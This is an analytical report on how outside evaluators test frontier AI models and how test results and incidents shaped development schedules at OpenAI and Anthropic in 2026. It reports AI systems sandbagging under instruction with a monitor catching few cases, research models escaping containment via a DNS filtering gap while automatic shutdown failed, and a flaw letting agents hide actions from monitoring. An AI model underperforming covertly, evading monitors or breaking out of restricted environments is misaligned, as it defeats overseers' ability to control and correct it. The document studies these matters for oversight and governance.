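Testing an early checkpoint gives outside evaluators more time, but their conclusions then apply to a version that customers won't use. The evaluators can rarely check how much the model changed afterwards, so they rely on the developer's word that the differences were small.

Refusals lower scores. A model that can solve half of a set of tasks but refuses 40% of them at random will score 30%. Evaluators can exclude the refused tasks, but a model tends to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, so the remaining tasks may be a poor guide to the risk. A helpful-only version mostly avoids this problem. OpenAI says that organisations testing its models in biology and cybersecurity received versions both with and without safety mitigations.

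Usage limits are easy to underestimate. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of AI developers, one respondent said that evaluators had higher quotas than ordinary customers but still faced explicit caps. Suppose four groups equally share a developer's limit of 2 million tokens a minute, so that each gets 720 million tokens a day. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's hacking suite, at 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 17.75 billion tokens, which would take a group almost 25 days. With only five days, the group would have to limit each attempt to about 10 million tokens. In AISI's experiment, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than that, so the group would miss those successes and might not realise it.

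If evaluators can't see a model's reasoning traces, they often can't tell why it failed. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model didn't know the right one or deliberately withheld it (sandbagging). OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to GPT-5's reasoning, and says this helped them identify sandbagging and scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) that they might otherwise have missed. Traces are still imperfect evidence, since a model can reason without writing everything down.

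Background information helps evaluators decide what to test and how to read the results. If they know the developer's internal scores, they can notice when their own are suspiciously low and check for a broken tool. If they know how the developer ran its tests, they can look for what it missed. Evaluators without this information may spend most of a short access period rediscovering what the developer already knows.

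Some tests, such as Anthropic's repeat audit of Mythos Preview, require access to the model's internals. An outsider who can only send prompts and read answers can't run them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this black-box access, and they propose matching the level of access to the stakes:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be enough |
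|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and outputs, with minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Some internals, such as token probabilities, with substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| 3 | Full internals and fine-tuning, with comprehensive information | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, and the three levels are an attempt to define it. Deeper access carries risks. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size, and an evaluator who works with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with restricted interfaces, temporary accounts and a member of staff assigned to deal with evaluators. That seems right for theft and leaks, but restricted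 interfaces take time to build, which is another reason to start before the release candidate exists.

### How long evaluators have had

Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is shorter than the one to two weeks AISI had set aside for its lightest tier with quality checks and reporting, so a clean result would be fairly weak evidence. Charnock and colleagues found that access before release ranged across the industry from none to more than 20 business days.

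Other evaluations come too late to affect the release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports from early 2025 on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 that METR produced without DeepSeek's involvement. Evaluators don't need permission to test a public model, but they face the same safeguards and rate limits as ordinary customers.

In 2026, outside evaluators began to assess companies as well as models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw reasoning traces, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of which models are being released at the time. In the autumn, evaluators agreed to work inside OpenAI for weeks or months.

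| Evaluation | Time | Access | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo and AISI on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week, 2025 | Model before release | Results before release |
| METR on several developers | February to March 2026 | Best internal models, reasoning traces, company information | Not tied to a release |
| METR on research at Anthropic | 11 weeks, 2026 | Embedded staff | Not tied to a release |
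| Transluce on OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, reasoning traces, selected tests | Not tied to a release |
| Apollo on OpenAI's training and internal use | Four months from late 2026 | Selected models, checkpoints and records | During development |

Evaluators with longer periods are answering broader questions, so their access is not simply more generous than the shortest period. A developer could give METR eleven weeks to study its research and still give AISI four days with the next release candidate.

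### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, Axios reported that some testers were getting far less time before releases than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single rate-limited connection with other testers, so they quickly used up their allowance and couldn't run large or thorough evaluations. Axios did not say how many testers had complained or which models they meant, so its report doesn't show how common the problem is. But it is consistent with the Sonnet 4.5 figure and the previous year's complaints about OpenAI's testing time.

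Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thought that evaluators get short periods and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who publishes a harsh report risks a worse place in the queue next time, even without a threat from the developer. Declining payment doesn't remove this pressure. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but it accepts access and free tokens, which it needs most.

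OpenAI describes the same arrangements differently. It says it offers to pay all its assessors, partly to keep the field well funded, and never makes payment depend on the results. It says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by CAISI and AISI with concrete improvements to the company's systems.

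Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI is describing the quality of access, while the testers mostly complain about how little time they had. An evaluator may get full reasoning traces and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, but only for four days.

OpenAI's contract terms are harder to reconcile with independence. According to the excerpts it published, outputs from unreleased models are confidential, and assessors need written approval before publishing anything. Under these terms, an evaluator who found a serious danger a week before launch could tell OpenAI but could not warn the public without OpenAI's permission.

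Developers have good reasons to control access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models' activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries in cyber evaluations run by two outside partners. Such tests sometimes use lowered safeguards, so outside evaluators need containment as good as the developer's.

### Working inside OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a model's test scores can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model. The paper proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company, with the same access as employees.

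In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so it complements capability evaluations.

METR is probably best placed to influence a model before it is finished. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can sample checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.

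Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

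The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception. It can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce.

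If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. This lets evaluators bypass the people whose work they are assessing, but appeals still end within OpenAI's own structure, and six weeks is a short time to appeal a refusal.

Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of non-public information. The committee gets the full report, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't learn what it finds in the models that outsiders can't otherwise test. In return, Transluce may disclose which requests OpenAI declined and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

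Apollo has similar rights, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report when OpenAI declines to confirm something. This keeps rumours out of the report, but when an employee gives a warning, readers may learn only that some information is missing.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask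 to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its head of frontier assurances said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo was also unhappy by early December. Its head of research said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that is right, Apollo could spend four months inside the company without being able to answer all four of its questions.

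Embedding clearly improves the timing of outside work. Its effect on independence is mixed, because evaluators see more but rely on the company for their desks, devices and approved contacts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or refute. This would make narrow access easier to notice. If a company claims that no model has attempted subversion during internal use but shows evaluators only the records of one training run, readers can see that the evidence is too limited to support the claim.

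Publication rules also affect timing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is normal for security flaws, since publishing one early helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that the company's tests are weak, which readers would want to know before the next release.

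### External review at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further by giving the safety evaluator METR employee-level access to its systems. Abdullahi (2026) reported the arrangement in October in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. However, readers of METR's later report on AI research still couldn't see much of the evidence behind it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy also requires an outside review of a Risk Report when the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves and Anthropic has also concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can request a review in other cases. Anthropic had not concluded in August that it had reached the threshold, so METR's review of that month's report apparently went beyond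 what this rule required.

To keep the review independent, neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see the whole report except for legally necessary redactions. They have to protect confidential information, but Anthropic can't otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of how it handled the review.

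The timing of outside review is weaker. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer first approve the report and decide whether development or deployment can go ahead. The report then goes to the board and the Trust, and within a week after that to outside reviewers. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, though METR's review of the August report took almost three months to appear. Even a punctual review would follow the decision, so it could only influence later decisions. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, which would fix part of the problem.

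About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review could confirm that a report came out on time, but it doesn't cover whether the report was correct.

### Audits required by law

All these arrangements depend on a company's willingness to continue them. But an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

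A legal duty to undergo audits prevents a developer from ending them after a critical one. It doesn't guarantee independence, because if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient in order to be hired again. Yearly audits are also too infrequent to replace testing before a release or during training, because at the recent pace, time horizons would grow tenfold between audits.

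Audits are better suited to checking procedures than to checking models, because procedures change more slowly. An auditor could compare the access a developer promised outside evaluators with the access they received: when each checkpoint arrived, how many tokens they could use, and which requests the developer turned down.

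## How evaluation results change a development schedule

When a test gives a worrying result, developers have to decide how much of their plan to change. They have six main options and often combine several.

| Response | When it makes sense | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The score is well below the alert threshold and the test was sound | None |
| Test further | The score is near a threshold or hard to interpret | Days to months |
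| Add safeguards | The model may have a dangerous ability that safeguards can contain | Small, if the safeguards already exist |
| Restrict access | Some users need the ability and others would abuse it | Most customers wait |
| Delay release | The protections for public use aren't ready | The launch moves, but training can continue |
| Pause training | The model could do harm while still in development | The launch moves, and later models may slip too |

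Delaying a release and pausing training protect against different dangers. Delaying a release keeps a model away from criminals, but staff may still be using it inside the company. Pausing training stops a model from getting stronger, but the developer still has to guard the saved checkpoints, which are as capable as before.

A pause can also hold up safety work. When OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models in September 2026, it stopped evaluations as well as training, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). During a slowdown the month before, OpenAI had reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first.

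Pausing training is usually the most expensive option. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, leaving that many idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million. A developer would normally find other work for most of them, so the hardware cost is probably lower, though losing time to competitors may matter more.

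### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

A model's scores may be worrying without proving that it has crossed a capability threshold. In that case, a cautious developer adds safeguards as soon as it can no longer show that the model is below the threshold, and finishes the tests afterwards. A less cautious developer could keep testing and add safeguards only once it had proof.

Anthropic first applied this rule in full to a frontier release in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It had not confirmed the ability in Opus 4 but could not rule it out, so it launched the model with the safeguards in place and kept studying the question. Classifiers blocked a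 narrow range of weapons-related requests, and tighter security made the model's weights harder to steal.

Anthropic did rule out the next threshold up. It also released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without the stronger safeguards. The rule therefore led to different safeguards for different models.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might act on doubt. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and H the expected harm from releasing such a model unprotected. Let e be the share of that harm that the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost, including the legitimate work they block. The safeguards are worth adding when

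p × e × H > C, or p > C / (eH)

If the possible harm is 50 times the cost of safeguards that would prevent 80% of it, the developer should add them whenever the probability of harm is above 2.5%. A response that costs ten times as much and prevents the same share is worthwhile only above 25%. The same uncertain result can therefore justify new safeguards without justifying a pause in training. Nobody can estimate the possible harm accurately, but when it is far greater than the cost of a response, it is a mistake to wait until harm is more likely than not.

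The rule's main weakness is that "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. No evaluation can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a developer that took the phrase literally would apply its strongest safeguards to every model. In practice, the developer decides how much evidence is enough, often through detailed choices about scoring.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got 63% of the questions right on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. But Astra had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. Astra was above the warning level on three of four tests, and on this one only because of the adjustment. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology. It said that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion.

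OpenAI used four other tests for the Critical level in biology, and Astra did not reach the warning level on any of them. OpenAI called these warning levels preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology.

That conclusion also depends on Astra having performed at its full ability. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. It caught nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra had underperformed on the biology tests, but conceded that it probably couldn't catch covert underperformance reliably.

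### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI applied the same rule to cybersecurity in August 2026, at a higher level of danger. After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

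OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and expanded tests of the safeguards customers would face. Its framework calls for safeguards during development when a model "reaches" the Critical threshold, so OpenAI acted somewhat earlier than that wording requires.

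OpenAI did not stop all development, though. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI listed new controls the same day it announced the possible rating, so even a strict reading of the framework may not have required a long halt. A developer that prepares its safeguards in advance can comply with such a rule with almost no pause.

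On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of Astra work that had not yet moved to the more secure systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, but in its own post that day OpenAI still said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

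OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but kept some smaller experiments on hold. It confirmed the Critical rating four days later, on September 1. So the company resumed its most important training once it was satisfied with the new safety and security requirements, without waiting to determine what Astra could do.

The phased release of Astra began on September 3 with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI promised access to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "in the coming days", but kept the most advanced cybersecurity abilities restricted to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

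OpenAI probably saved time by acting before it had confirmed the model's rating. It released the model 27 days after the first warning, and the rating was unconfirmed for the first 25 of those days. If it had waited for confirmation on September 1 before starting the same work, and the work had taken just as long, it would have released the model on September 28. Staff would also have spent most of August using a possibly Critical model under weaker controls.

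Other developers may need more than 27 days. OpenAI had already been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It had also been rebuilding its research security since July because of the Hugging Face incident.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI had retired two of its older cyber tests because they were too easy for models. One replacement, ExploitBench, uses 41 known security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

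Astra could have got its perfect score without succeeding on every attempt, because the model gets five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any of them succeeds completely. A model that succeeded on only 56% of its attempts at each flaw would have about an even chance of a perfect score. This scoring is still sensible for a safety decision, because an attacker can retry too.

OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one that was already public. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

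These two benchmarks don't quite match the threshold because both start from known flaws. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI's expert-led assessments came closer, as Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks. OpenAI had to generalise from these targets to "many" systems, which seems reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in wide use. The rating therefore relied on judgement rather than a single score.

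The evidence was strong enough that waiting for more would have added little. An outside expert might dispute whether Astra had met every part of the definition, but would find it hard to argue that OpenAI could have ruled out Astra having reached the threshold.

### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring would take roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights.

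Much of the compute in reinforcement learning is used for inference, because the model has to attempt each task many times. Suppose inference accounts for 70% of a training run's compute. Monitoring all of that inference would add 14% to the total, so a 100-day run would take 114 days unless the developer added more computers. The extra 14 days would match the two-week pause and would recur on every run.

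A developer should include monitoring in its schedule from the beginning. If monitoring added 14% to the length of every run, the total delay would soon exceed that of a pause, though a pause attracts more attention. The added time also gives managers under pressure a reason to reduce monitoring on work that seems safe. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out the models that broke into Hugging Face.

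### Separating the evaluation from the incident

OpenAI's summer slowdown had two causes only weeks apart, and at least part of it would have happened without Astra's test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that, at a conference earlier in the same week as the Astra announcement, OpenAI staff had described slowing research to improve security. Forlini dates the presentation to August 5, the day before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

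| Delay or restriction | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Halt to research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face incident |
| Pause of Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Astra's test results |
| Monitoring of all Astra use that involves tools | Astra's test results |
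| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run, until August 28 | Both |
| Slower and more restricted release of Astra | Mainly Astra's test results |

OpenAI has given different explanations. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. In September it wrote that the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to harden its training infrastructure. The September explanation is probably more reliable because it fits the timing better and refers to the pause itself.

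The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute to one cause. The run involved future versions of Astra, so the possible Critical rating was an obvious reason for caution. But OpenAI said it held the run because it wanted higher safety and security standards for the training environment, and it had already begun raising those standards after the incident.

It is also unclear how long the test results delayed the release. OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra. If it had planned to release the model after August 7, the total delay was less than 27 days, and some of that may have come from the earlier training pause.

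The test results clearly changed who could use Astra, how closely OpenAI watched it, and which internal work could continue. Their effect on training, which was the most expensive thing to stop, is much less certain.

### The September pause

Less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI stopped training again, and this time no capability score was involved. On September 20, while trying to answer a research question, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS (the internet's system for looking up addresses) and used it to contact an outside chatbot.

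The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August for its most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

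OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run with better alignment training. Abandoning the run probably disrupted a single model's schedule more than any other response OpenAI announced in 2026.

A better capability evaluation would not necessarily have prevented this. Such an evaluation can show that a model is good at finding gaps in a network, but the developer also has to test whether its own network has gaps and whether its shutdown works. These safeguard tests should be on the schedule too.

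OpenAI did use such tests to decide when to restart. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the incident, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the error in the source code in February but had not released a new version, because nobody yet knew it was a security problem.

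This is a sound way to end a pause, because the developer resumes when its defences pass a test. Outsiders still had to trust OpenAI's account of the result. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

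### Anthropic's choices

In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reported at the beginning of September that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK AI Security Institute test.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said on August 14 that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic probably began a pause of several weeks by that date or soon afterwards, and the pause was public by September 2. The statement and the pause are compatible, because a company may pause when its policy doesn't require it to. But a reader of the August report would not have predicted the pause, which is a little awkward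 for Anthropic's formal risk analysis.

The decision about Mythos Preview in April was similar, except that test results prompted it. Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of its hacking ability. It said in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model.

The formal analysis would have allowed a wider release. In it, Anthropic examined chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic expected, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The ability that worried the company most fell outside the part of its policy used to make release decisions.

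An evaluation changed the release of Mythos Preview, although no policy threshold required the change. Staff acted on a danger the policy had left out, which is partly encouraging. But different managers could have seen the same results, followed the same policy and released the model.

In November 2026, by contrast, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore did not have to add the safeguards required above that threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

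The doubt is reasonable, because a test of one model is weak evidence about the next if ability can jump between them. Even a long record of safe results provides limited reassurance. Suppose each new model has the same independent chance of crossing a threshold, and ten in a row have stayed below it. At 95% confidence, the chance that the next one crosses could still be as high as 26%. Developers can predict this more accurately if scores rise smoothly towards the threshold, but Mowshowitz is concerned about the case where they don't.

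A developer that accepts this has to either prepare the next level of safeguards while its models are still passing their evaluations, or be ready to hold back a finished model until the safeguards exist. Anthropic's pause on general releases at the end of November was closer to the second approach.

### Rules or discretion

Evaluation results do not determine schedules on their own, since similar results can lead to different decisions. Mythos Preview and Astra could both find and exploit unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems. Anthropic kept its model from the public, while OpenAI planned to give Astra to paying customers within days of its launch. Timing explains part of the difference, since OpenAI had five more months to develop safeguards, and Anthropic itself released a safer version of Mythos in June. But the companies also had different rules. OpenAI's framework had a cybersecurity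 threshold that determined which protections to build, and the company could release the model once it judged them sufficient.

Bad results should delay a release even when they are inconvenient. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Axios reported that OpenAI called the decline serious. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving maths competition problems that take a person about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under 4 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. The institute also had limited testing time and could not complete its tests of how well people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent.

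OpenAI released Astra anyway and published these findings with it. The decline in monitorability crossed no threshold because OpenAI's framework rated the model only on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had reasons to proceed, including better results on most of its alignment evaluations and broader monitoring of the released model. Still, the decline was a worrying safety result, and OpenAI launched the model on schedule, two days after confirming the Critical rating.

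These companies also faced pressures other than test results and incidents. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development, and some people in the industry thought the summer pauses were a direct result of the letter. Both companies were also preparing to go public, which gave them reasons to look careful and to keep shipping.

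Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive about OpenAI's August pause. According to Axios, she argued that pacing does not mean a fixed delay and that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards.

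A developer could reconcile these views by publishing the tests its safeguards must pass before a paused run restarts and letting an outside group confirm the result. The length of the pause would then depend on the work, as Toner wants, and outsiders could check it, as Adler wants. In August and October, OpenAI explained what it had improved, but it alone decided when the improvements were sufficient. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts last.

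Evaluations had the most predictable effect on safeguards and access. Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of a threshold it had set in advance, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra for the same reason. The effect on training decisions was less predictable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards for it are ready. Yet the broad training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 all followed incidents. The hold on OpenAI's largest run comes closest to a halt caused by a capability evaluation, but the company was already slowing down because its models had broken into another company's systems.

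## Evaluation teams, staffing and authority

The people who run an evaluation rarely decide how the developer responds to the results. A developer has to choose where its evaluators work, who reads their reports, who can stop a launch and who pays for the computers the tests run on. These choices affect whether a worrying result reaches somebody who can act on it.

### Inside or outside the development team

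Most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build models, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The main reason is objectivity. Somebody who has spent six months on a model wants it to ship, and may accept the first innocent explanation for an alarming score. If the head of a product line sets an evaluator's pay, the evaluator has a reason not to delay that product, even if nobody asks for a favourable result.

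Separating evaluators from the development team also causes problems. Evaluators who first hear about a training run when they receive the checkpoint can't book specialists or build new tests in time. The people who trained the model usually know best how to elicit its capabilities. Evaluators who work apart from them may not know that the developer added a large biology dataset or trained the model to use a particular set of tools, so they elicit its capabilities poorly and report a score that is too low.

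These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because where evaluators work and whom they report to are separate choices. The chance of a useful warning is the chance that evaluators find a danger multiplied by the chance that they report it candidly once they have found it. The figures below are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Finds the danger | Reports it candidly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the development team | 90% | 70% | 63% |
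| Separate team with little contact | 70% | 95% | 67% |
| Works with developers, reports elsewhere | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The last row may be optimistic, since people who work together for months tend to start thinking alike. Some developers add methodology reviewers, who did not run the tests, to challenge the methods and conclusions. This helps catch honest mistakes as well as bias.

The Frontier Model Forum also describes separating the people who assess a model from those who decide what to do about it, which gives technical experts some protection from project pressure. The decision-maker should have the authority to stop a launch or a training run and be formally responsible for any remaining risk. When several teams share that responsibility, each can assume that another will object.

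The drawback is that the same person weighs both the danger and the revenue. An evaluator's influence then depends mostly on the report's contents and who else can read it.

### The decision path at each company

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published who decides.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Risk Report |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and, usually, outside experts |
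| Who decides | Chief executive, or somebody the chief executive names | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Role of the board | A committee can reverse decisions | Board and Trust learn of decisions, and must approve in one case |
| Who looks after resources | Chief executive, or the person named | Responsible Scaling Officer |

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper testing, seek independent opinions and decide whether the framework covers an ambiguous case, but it can't stop a launch. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This has a fair purpose, since a committee could otherwise block an urgent decision by never finishing its review, but it also means that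 a chief executive who expects an unwelcome recommendation doesn't have to wait for it.

The main check on the chief executive is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports and order a different course of action. But the framework does not require the committee to approve a launch beforehand, and reversing a decision does much less good once criminals have had access to the model.

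OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning are stricter, because they let any one of several senior leaders veto a training run. On paper, the head of safety can stop a run, while the Safety Advisory Group can only advise against releasing the model it produces. Having several vetoes helps less than it seems to if the leaders all read the same evidence. If three leaders would each spot a serious flaw 60% of the time and judged independently, all three would miss it about 6% of the time. If they all relied on one misleading report, they might miss it 40% of the time, no better than one leader. The dissent report that OpenAI asks for is therefore probably more valuable than the third veto.

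European law adds another oversight body, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes that company responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice and has its board oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The document refers readers back to the 2025 framework for deployment decisions and doesn't explain what the Irish board could do if it disagreed with a launch that the chief executive had approved.

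At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues before the report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the two. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust later receive the report and the internal criticism, so an evaluator's overruled objections still reach them.

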